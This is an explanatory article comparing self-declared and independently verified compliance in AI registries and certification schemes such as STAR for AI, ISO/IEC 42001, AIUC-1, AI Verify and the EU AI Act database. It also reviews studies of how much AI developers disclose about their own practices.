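# Self-attestation and verified compliance in voluntary AI registries and certifications

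## What is the difference between declaring compliance and having it verified?

An AI registry is a public or shared list of AI systems, or of the organisations that build them, with the information declared about each. Registries exist alongside voluntary pledges, in which companies promise to follow stated practices, and certification schemes, in which an outside body vouches for a company or its product. All of them are meant to let buyers, regulators and the public rely on a system without examining it themselves. Many list a developer because the developer says it meets the requirements. When a developer makes such a statement about its own product or organisation, it is called self-attestation. In verification, someone else checks the statement against evidence.

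Self-attestation is older than AI. Suppliers to the US government have scored their own computer security, software firms declare which components and licences their products contain, and app developers fill in the privacy labels on their own apps. This kind of activity is called conformity assessment. In ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that sets out its vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The word "demonstration" matters because a company can publish the same claim of compliance whether or not it fulfils the requirement.

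In a hypothetical case, a small company sells a customer-service chatbot and enters it in a voluntary AI registry. On the form, the company declares that it has tested the chatbot for safety, that it does not train on user data, that it uses only licensed training data, that the chatbot runs on a named base model (a large general-purpose model from another developer, which the company has adapted), and that it has a process for handling incidents. The registry publishes the entry.

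### The five parts of a claim

Any compliance claim has five parts: a requirement, the claim that someone meets it, the evidence for the claim, a check of that evidence, and a consequence if the claim is false. A scheme can list many participants without requiring evidence, checking it, or imposing consequences for false claims.

ISO defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which may be detailed or general. "Tested for safety" is very general because it doesn't specify the tests, the version tested or the pass mark. A company that spent one afternoon entering offensive questions into its chatbot has met this requirement in some sense, and no check could show otherwise. ISO (2025), in a draft of the companion standard ISO/IEC 17067 on designing assessment schemes, recommends writing requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where these apply. Lam,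 Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, similarly call for criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can get. Even a precise requirement can miss its purpose if it covers too little. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the example of a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord. Meeting it cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, because the standard leaves out the heating element.

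The claim is what ISO calls an attestation, meaning the issue of a statement that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements. ISO's draft counts listings in databases and on websites among such statements, next to certificates, marks and labels, so the chatbot's registry entry can be one in its own right. The definition has a condition that is easy to overlook. An attestation follows a decision, and the decision follows a review of the evidence. If the company ticked five boxes without reviewing anything, it has fallen short of the standard's idea of a declaration even if all five boxes happen to be correct. (Engineers also speak of cryptographic attestation, a signed record showing that data or code is unaltered or ran on stated hardware. It has nothing to do with a company's word about itself.)

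Evidence is material that would look different if the claim were false, such as test logs, contracts, data inventories and complaint records. The check compares the claim with that material. ISO defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness through the provision of objective evidence" and applies it to events that have already happened or results already obtained. For claims about an intended future use, ISO has a weaker term, validation, which confirms only that the claim is plausible. Verification can therefore settle whether the company tested the chatbot, but "We do not train on user data" is partly a promise about the future, and verification cannot settle that part.

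Declared and verified compliance also differ in what happens when a claim is false. Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers' own declarations are generally used where the risk from a non-conforming product is low, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. Under ISO's draft, schemes should control the use of certificates and marks through a legally enforceable agreement and specify who deals with fraudulent use. According to ISO/IEC 17000, an attestation does not provide a legal guarantee on its own. A customer who bought the chatbot relying on its registry entry would therefore need to seek a remedy under the sales contract or consumer law.

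### Who does the checking

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the product or is itself being assessed. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest and is typically a customer, such as a bank testing a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

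An audit by an outsider is not always a third-party audit. If the chatbot company hires a consultant to audit it, and the consultant acts on its behalf and under its control, ISO still counts the audit as first-party. Lam and colleagues also treat work by outside contractors as self-assessment if it lacks robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. ISO puts some regulators and consumer groups in the second-party category because they represent users. A third party can still be paid by the company it audits. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and Lam and colleagues accept the same arrangement for AI audits if the safeguards are rigorous. How well that arrangement works has to be tested empirically.

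The standard calls a first-party attestation, or self-attestation, a declaration, and a third-party attestation a certification. It has no special name for second-party attestation. Who tested and who signed are separate questions, because a company may sign its own declaration based on an independent laboratory's tests. A NIST presentation on secure software development ranks the combinations by how much confidence they provide. A supplier's declaration backed by its own tests ranks lowest, and certification backed by an accredited outside laboratory ranks much higher.

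Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier, laboratory or similar body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The chatbot company would get its certificate from a certification body, which would get its accreditation from an accreditation body. Carnahan and Phelps report that accreditation bodies, at the top of this chain, attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although peer assessment, in which similar bodies examine one another, gives some further support.

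ISO does not certify anyone, although people often speak of "ISO certification". It refers complaints about false claims of certification to the certification body concerned. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, lists forgery, certifiers that nobody has reason to trust, and inconsistency between competing programmes as weaknesses of certification. Independent checkers are also scarce. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the country's AI assurance market at more than 524 companies in 2024, and described third-party firms as a relatively small portion of it.

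### What a check can establish

A reader who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell whether a check confirmed that the company filled in a form, that a document exists, that a control operates, or that the company achieved the intended outcome.

The registry can confirm that the company ticked the box for the chatbot's incident process. With a little more effort, it can check that the company has a written incident procedure on file. To establish that the company follows the procedure, an assessor would need dated records showing that staff received complaints about bad answers and dealt with them as the procedure requires. Even those records wouldn't show whether the chatbot's answers improved. The company could log every complaint within the hour and still leave the chatbot quoting the wrong refund terms for months, because its procedure never required anyone to fix the cause.

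One common type of certificate, the management-system certificate, covers the documents and controls an organisation uses to run itself. Carnahan and Phelps describe how assessors compare documented policies and procedures with the standard, then audit on a continuing basis whether the organisation carries them out. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, identify ISO/IEC 42001 as the first standard of this type for AI. A certificate against such a standard is evidence about the organisation's procedures and habits, but weak evidence about how any one chatbot answers a customer.

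Outcomes are easier to check in older fields than in AI. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a performance standard for a water pipe, which sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for whether it does. Much of AI has no agreed equivalent, and Agarwal and Nene list the lack of standardised assessment procedures among the main gaps in AI governance.

Auditors also differ in whether they test the system themselves. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company does the testing and the auditor examines the quality of the evidence it submits. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping, but they base their own framework on indirect verification, partly because it is efficient at scale and partly because auditors who run the tests may lack the distance to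 judge their own rigour. The concern about rigour is fair, but indirect verification makes the auditor depend on what the company chose to record and hand over, so the auditor is poorly placed to catch a company that is lying.

For the chatbot, a serious check of each declaration would take roughly the following.

| Declaration | What a check would take |
|---|---|
| Tested for safety | Obtain the test records, match them to the version now in use, and rerun a sample of the tests |
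| Does not train on user data | Trace stored conversations to every place they go, including the base model's supplier, and inspect what goes into training |
| Uses only licensed training data | Match a complete inventory of datasets to licences, for the base model as well as the company's own additions |
| Runs on the named base model | Compare the model in service with the named one, through its files or the supplier's account records |
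| Has an incident process | Read the procedure, then follow several real or staged incidents through it |

Checking the claims about user data, licensed data and the base model requires information from outside the company. The company bought access to a model that someone else trained, and it probably knows little more about that model's training data than its own customers do, so it could declare "only licensed data" in good faith and be wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the developers of the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. The incident process has a different problem because there is nothing to measure it against. Agarwal and Nene write that in most jurisdictions, AI incident reporting has no legal mandate,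 standard taxonomy, systematic procedure or certification mechanism.

### Not disclosed, not done, falsely declared

If a researcher looks for the chatbot's safety tests and finds nothing, that shows only non-disclosure. Non-compliance means that the company does not meet the requirement, and a false declaration means that it says it does when it does not. The company may have run excellent tests and kept the results private. Or it may have run none and never claimed to, in which case it has not complied but has not made a false declaration. To show a false declaration, the researcher must establish both what the company stated and what was true, and usually only the company has the records needed to establish the truth. Studies that rely on public documents therefore often measure only disclosure.

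Unlike the chatbot's registry, New York City's Local Law 144 is mandatory. It requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion, and employers must publish the audit report and post a notice for applicants. But the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, and Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article on research into the law, explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6 per cent) and 13 notices (3.3 per cent). These counts can't establish the rate of compliance, because they don't show how many of the employers used tools covered by the law. The number that failed to publish a required audit could be anywhere from none, if only the 18 used such tools, to 373,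 if all 391 did.

A missing report also does not prove that an employer skipped the audit. Researchers quoted by Consumer Reports reasoned that employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold those that showed bias, since a published finding of discrimination could attract lawsuits. Lawyers might even advise employers that withholding an audit was safer, though it broke the law. An employer that took this advice would have had the audit done and disclosed nothing, without making a false declaration. The published reports may therefore be more favourable than the audits as a whole.

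According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and cited inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency struggled to identify non-compliance, particularly where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

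A false declaration need not involve a lie, either. Say the chatbot company names its base model correctly in January and switches to a cheaper one in March. From March the entry is a false listing, meaning an entry whose declared claim is untrue when someone relies on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The two standard remedies in conformity assessment are an expiry date and surveillance, which is ISO's term for repeating assessment activities to keep a statement valid. NIST's presentation adds that whoever issues a declaration must re-evaluate it when something changes. Where a registry has none of these safeguards, or nobody enforces them, false listings will tend to accumulate as the entries age, even if every company was honest when it registered.

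## What do AI registries and certification schemes check before they list a system?

Most AI registries list a system once its owner has filled in a form. Schemes with further requirements vary widely in what they check. For one certificate, an auditor may spend days reviewing a company's policies without ever trying its chatbot, while another scheme involves testing the chatbot with many hostile prompts. Buyers can easily miss the difference between a self-completed questionnaire and an audited certificate, because both may appear on the same registry page.

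### Public-sector algorithm registers

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms their own agencies use. The Netherlands opened its national Algorithm Register in December 2022 without legally requiring agencies to fill it. An agency completes a standard form on what the algorithm does, why the agency uses it, what data it takes in, how staff can intervene and which risk assessments the agency has done. The agency then publishes the entry and remains responsible for its content. Each entry has a status, such as in development, in use or out of use, which the agency must keep up to date.

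The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard uses a similar form, with a short public summary and a longer technical part. It began in 2021 as a voluntary standard, and in February 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments. A central team reads each draft record before it goes on the government's website. The team can spot empty fields or explanations that outsiders wouldn't understand, but it does not test the tool. If a department writes that caseworkers review every recommendation, but in practice they approve them all unread, the record would not show this.

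Legislators, state auditors and people making freedom-of-information requests can expose a public body's misleading entry long after it is published. A private company in a voluntary registry faces less of this scrutiny, so more depends on what the registry checks before it lists a system.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry body that writes security standards for online computing services. It runs the STAR Registry, a public list of providers and the assurance documents they submit. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the rules for AI services, which are based on the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance measures, and on a questionnaire in which a company describes how its service implements each measure.

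At Level 1 the company completes the questionnaire itself and submits it through the Alliance's platform, which publishes the listing once the submission meets the Alliance's requirements. No outside auditor takes part. The chatbot company from the earlier example might write that only two engineers can open stored conversations and that a manager reviews their access every quarter. A customer would learn more from this than from a ticked box, but would have only the company's word for it until someone asked for evidence, such as the last quarterly review.

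These self-assessments had varied in quality, and customers often had to interpret them themselves, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025). In June 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) therefore introduced Valid-AI-ted, an automated check in which a large language model grades a cloud provider's Level 1 submission. A version for the AI questionnaire followed in November. A passing score earns a badge. The Alliance says the badge means that the self-assessment met benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity".

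The software grades what the company has written about itself, so a company that fully described an imaginary control could outscore one that badly described a real control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* says that companies receive a score and guidance on improving their submissions. THE Journal reported that when the original tool launched, the Alliance's members could submit as often as they liked for free. A company can follow such guidance by tightening its security or by rewriting its answers, and either could raise its score. I still expect the badge to screen out empty and careless submissions, which is useful to a customer comparing twenty suppliers.

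The Cloud Security Alliance nevertheless says that a company with this badge receives a "STAR for AI Level 1 certification". Under ISO's definitions, a self-assessment is a declaration rather than a certification, and the Alliance could at most certify the quality of the answers on this evidence.

Level 2 requires an outside auditor. The company extends an existing audit to cover the AI Controls Matrix. That audit can be for ISO/IEC 27001 (a standard for managing information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (its counterpart for managing AI) or SOC 2 (an auditor's report on the controls at a service company). The requirements seem to have been lighter when the level was new. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, was the first company to submit both of what the Cloud Security Alliance then called precursor components: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a self-assessment on the AI questionnaire.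 The Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that the remaining component was a Valid-AI-ted score. Under those requirements, an outside auditor had examined Zendesk's management of AI, but only software had to read its answers about the additional AI controls. The Alliance now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment that also covers those controls. Two Level 2 listings from different dates may therefore rest on different evidence, so a buyer needs to know when and how each company qualified.

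The Alliance's overview describes the steps for getting listed but gives no expiry period for a Level 1 entry and no grounds for removing one.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then sets up what the standard calls an AI management system: policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, records and regular internal reviews. Once this system is running, the company hires a certification body.

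The audit has two stages. *Module 5*, startiso's training guide to the process, describes Stage 1 as a review of the documents, the scope and the company's readiness, without a pass or fail. In Stage 2, one to three months later, the auditors look for evidence that the company does what it has documented. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, a certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate before it expires.

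In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements for certification bodies. BSI, the British standards body, links the standard to a shortage of qualified auditors and doubts about their independence.

None of this involves testing a model. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a management-system standard, not a technical specification for individual AI systems, and says that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers product certification, which applies to a particular product, process or service.

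If the chatbot company holds the certificate, its auditors have seen evidence that someone there is responsible for the chatbot's risks, that staff assess those risks on a schedule, and that they record failures and follow them up. A customer still does not know how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, whether a hostile user can get it to reveal other people's orders, what data went into the base model, or which base model is running today. Each organisation also sets its own risk criteria under the standard. One company could accept wrong answers 1% of the time and another 10%, and both could pass if they followed their own procedures. The certificate might not cover the chatbot at all, if the company limited its scope to a different department.

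The Cloud Security Alliance reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the STAR Registry, but the certificate is not a test result for any version of Claude.

Certifying management is still reasonable, because test results go out of date as products change, while a sound procedure for testing every version remains useful. But a procedure is only as good as its tests. Autischer and colleagues rebuilt a model that recognised emotions in faces for an art installation, then assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They assessed two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. The original data contained too little information about race and age to show whether the model worked equally well for different groups. After they adapted the datasets,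 technical tests exposed further problems in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. The improved model met the criteria for both dimensions. Running the tests revealed faults that the earlier paperwork had not, but the researchers were assessing their own work on one small system, so the case can't show how often a review of documents alone would miss such faults.

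### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to product certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a customer database to carry out tasks, often with little supervision. If the chatbot company let its chatbot issue refunds, the company could submit the chatbot for AIUC-1 certification.

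Schellman was the first audit firm AIUC authorised. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that typically takes four to eight weeks after the company has chosen which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and tests, and helps to fill them. It then attacks the agents with realistic hostile scenarios to see whether they invent facts, leak data, produce harmful content or misuse their tools. Finally, the auditor judges the evidence against the standard. AIUC, not the auditor, issues the certificate, according to Schellman's description of the partnership.

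Sensiba, a second audit firm, which has provisional accreditation, writes that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and that a company needs technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC-1 is the only scheme here with a retesting interval that roughly matches the pace at which AI products change.

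*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data the audit covers. A certificate may therefore not cover the version of the agent that a customer buys. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society categories, which rely heavily on judgement.

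The vendor also picks and pays its auditor, as it would for most certificates. In February 2026, a listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, showed only one accredited auditor. The pool has since grown, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the part of the audit that covers governance and operational controls. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, whereas three national accreditation bodies accredit BSI for ISO/IEC 42001.

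Zeltser thinks the most serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed.

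The founders' argument has some force, but only for agents that AIUC insures, and only if claims arrive soon enough and are large enough to outweigh the income from certifying. Schellman's account of the process raises another problem. Schellman says that, as the auditor, it only assesses clients and may not help them prepare, but AIUC helps the company fix its gaps and then tests the result. ISO's rules forbid certification bodies to consult for the clients they certify, because people are poor judges of their own advice. I trust AIUC-1's attack tests as evidence that somebody tried to break a particular agent, but I give less weight to the certificate as an independent verdict.

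The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies on the STAR Registry add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their listings. One company's page may then show a self-assessment, a badge from a language model, an ISO certificate and a trustmark for one agent.

### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, also tests products, but the developer does the testing. The developer answers questions about its processes, runs technical tests on its own system and receives a report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI Verify among the very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks to test against. It also groups AI Verify with other published methods that are voluntary.

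AI Verify sets no pass mark and issues no certificate that could expire or be withdrawn. The developer decides who sees the report, which invites the selective publication that researchers suspected with New York's bias audits. Singapore's separate governance framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, an accreditation mechanism. Until similar measures exist, AI Verify can help an honest developer find faults but gives outsiders little protection against a dishonest one.

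### The EU's mandatory database

Unlike the voluntary schemes above, the EU's AI Act makes registration mandatory for some systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems for these uses are treated as high-risk unless an exception applies. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must enter these high-risk systems in an EU database. For most of the listed uses, the provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself, so a mandatory entry can rest on self-attestation, as a voluntary one can.

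The exception, in Article 6(3), gives providers still more room. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk although it serves a listed use. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide to the 2026 amendments, sets out the test. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet one of four conditions:

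- it performs only a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing human judgement unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment on the Annex III list.

A tool that only converts job applications into a common format might qualify for the exception, but one that ranks the applicants would be hard to fit under any of the four conditions. The exception never covers systems that profile people. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers must also judge an agent as a whole, so they cannot split a recruitment agent into harmless-looking steps and exempt each one.

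A provider that relies on the exception to judge its own system not high-risk must document its reasoning and register the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected, and the Council and Parliament kept the duty in a simplified form. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force. It also postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

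A company that makes this judgement exempts itself from the Act's high-risk requirements. If the Commission's proposal had passed, outsiders would have had no list of the companies that had done so. Because the registration duty remains, a researcher or a rival can see the claim and dispute it, but the provider keeps its full reasoning private unless an authority asks for it.

No official approves the claim before the entry appears, so entries in the mandatory database are checked no more beforehand than those in many voluntary registries. Afterwards, however, national authorities can use Article 80 of the Act to investigate a system that they suspect a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk. They can order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain systems, including many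 whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. For these, the AI Office can enter premises, examine records, order access to the system, and fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information. The operators of voluntary schemes can at most withdraw a badge or certificate.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Governments also usually choose self-assessment when they write rules and guidance for AI. The survey by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers the EU and 19 countries and territories that host no frontier AI developer, including the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills relevant to general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task). They split these texts into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded what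 each one requires and of whom. AI tools helped with much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety of them (66 per cent) provide for self-assessment and 30 (22 per cent) allow an independent third party. These sets overlap because some texts offer a choice, so some of the provisions that allow a third party also let a company assess itself. Depending on the size of the overlap, between 17 and 46 provisions provide for neither. Some of those probably assign the work to the state, since 30 provisions place the duty on a national authority and 23 set up bodies or programmes without requiring anyone to be checked.

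The 66 per cent figure describes texts, not companies or AI systems. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Long, detailed documents also produce more provisions than short ones. New South Wales, for example, supplies 13 of Australia's 25. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. They also left out voluntary commitments by industry, so the count excludes schemes such as STAR for AI and AIUC-1.

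Two of their other findings help explain why self-assessment is so common. First, when governments call for independent checks, these tend to come from regulators that already had the power to require them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, advises financial firms to get outside cybersecurity reviews of their AI suppliers, much as they would for any supplier. Second, most provisions name a kind of test without defining a pass. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions, but the great majority leave out the threshold, the benchmark and the conditions for failure, so an independent assessor would have little to hold a company to.

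Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used a different method and reached a compatible result. They scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and found that most of the countries were better prepared in institutions and organisation than in verification and compliance.

The table sets the schemes side by side. "Mandatory" marks those that the law or the government imposes.

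| Scheme | Who makes the claim | Check before listing or issue | How long it lasts and how it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public agency | The agency's own review | Agency updates the entry or marks the algorithm as out of use |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (mandatory for central departments) | Public body | Central team reads the record | Public body updates the record |
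| STAR for AI Level 1 | Provider | Submission requirements; optional scoring by a language model | No period or removal grounds in the Alliance's overview |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | Provider | Outside audit on an ISO or SOC 2 route | Depends on the route |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Two-stage audit of the management system | Three years, with yearly surveillance; certifier can suspend or withdraw |
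| AIUC-1 | Vendor of the agent | AIUC's attack tests and an auditor's review of code, logs and documents | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |
| AI Verify | Developer | Developer's own tests, with no listing | No certificate to expire |
| EU database, high-risk systems (mandatory) | Provider | For most listed uses, the provider's own conformity assessment | Authorities can order correction or withdrawal of the system |
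| EU database, systems judged not high-risk (mandatory) | Provider | Provider's own documented reasoning | Authorities can overturn the classification |

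## How complete and accurate are AI developers' own declarations?

When a scheme lists companies on their own word, the list is only as reliable as their declarations. Several research teams have tried to find out how complete and accurate AI developers' declarations are. Most had only public documents to work from, so they mainly measured disclosure.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Apple joined in 2024. The companies made eight commitments:

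- to attack their own models in search of faults, which is known as red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with governments and one another;
- to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws, usually through a "bug bounty";
- to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
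- to do research on risks to society;
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set up no monitoring, and a company that broke a promise faced no penalty.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Agreement of 76% is modest for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

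One indicator covers insider threats, such as an employee who might steal or leak model weights. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran a detection programme covering its own models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its published safety policy mentions an insider-risk programme. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers, but it scored zero because the researchers found no evidence that it used such a programme for its own AI. OpenAI also scored zero, as the researchers found no evidence either way.

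In the published abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

These averages depend partly on how the researchers scored promises that didn't apply to a company. Eight of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and all eight received full credit for the promise to mark such content. In the study's detailed tables, Palantir also received full credit for weight security because it does not appear to develop frontier models, which raises the average for that commitment from 17% to 23%. Leaving out all these automatic credits would lower the overall average to about 50%, so the main result still holds.

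The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The scores don't show whether members are more careful or just publish more.

Companies that had taken some action often still scored zero. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming, because it didn't show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Scores could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation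 there.

### When silence is a fair defence

The companies' best defence is that they are right to keep some security measures private, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights also helps people who want to steal them. Also, only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have fully kept the other seven and still scored zero on many of the indicators for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points.

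They reply that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk. That seems right, since a thief learns almost nothing from hearing that an insider-risk programme exists, but a customer doesn't learn much from it either. A company has good reason to withhold the details that would show whether the programme works, and an outsider could judge those details only by inspecting the controls in confidence.

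The same defence does not work for bug bounties. A bug bounty depends on people knowing about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 34%. The companies that disclosed no bug bounty for their AI probably didn't have one.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman on how little the commitment demanded. He said the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but excluded serious problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Assessments also disagreed about what OpenAI's programme covered, even though it was public. According to the article, it excluded issues with OpenAI's models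 altogether, but Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that it had extended the programme to model issues.

Some companies also declared that they had kept their promises, but the researchers did not always agree. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers gave credit only for information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems. These are the closest the study comes to finding false declarations, but it doesn't establish that either claim was false, because the White House never defined "information sharing" and Salesforce had not fully described its programme.

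### Two indexes of what developers publish

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main models, such as the largest sources of licensed data or the energy used in training. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

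Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model. On the 34 indicators covering data, computing power and other resources, they scored about 9 on average, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. So public documents would seldom help the chatbot company check its claim about licensed training data.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers changed most of the test, with 55 of the 100 indicators new and only nine left the same. Participation also fell. In 2024, 14 developers wrote their own transparency reports for the index, but in 2025 only seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted agreed to do so. Some of the decline was real, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

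The index also indicates how much a search of public documents can miss. For the six scored companies that sent no report, the researchers and an AI agent searched for the information in parallel. Per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found for an average of eight. People still had to check the agent's results because some only looked relevant. Companies then had a chance to respond to their draft scores, and by the end of the process scores had risen by almost 10 points on average. A study of public documents may therefore report that a company has disclosed nothing when the search missed the disclosure.

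*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a similar exercise for 30 widely used AI agents. It covers 45 pieces of information about each agent, and the researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The gaps were much larger on safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23.

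Certificates were much easier to find. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or one of the ISO standards for managing security and AI. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, listed several compliance credentials and named an outside firm that had tried to break into its system, but it did not publish the method or the results.

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when their search turned up nothing and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. They ran no experiments on the agents. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

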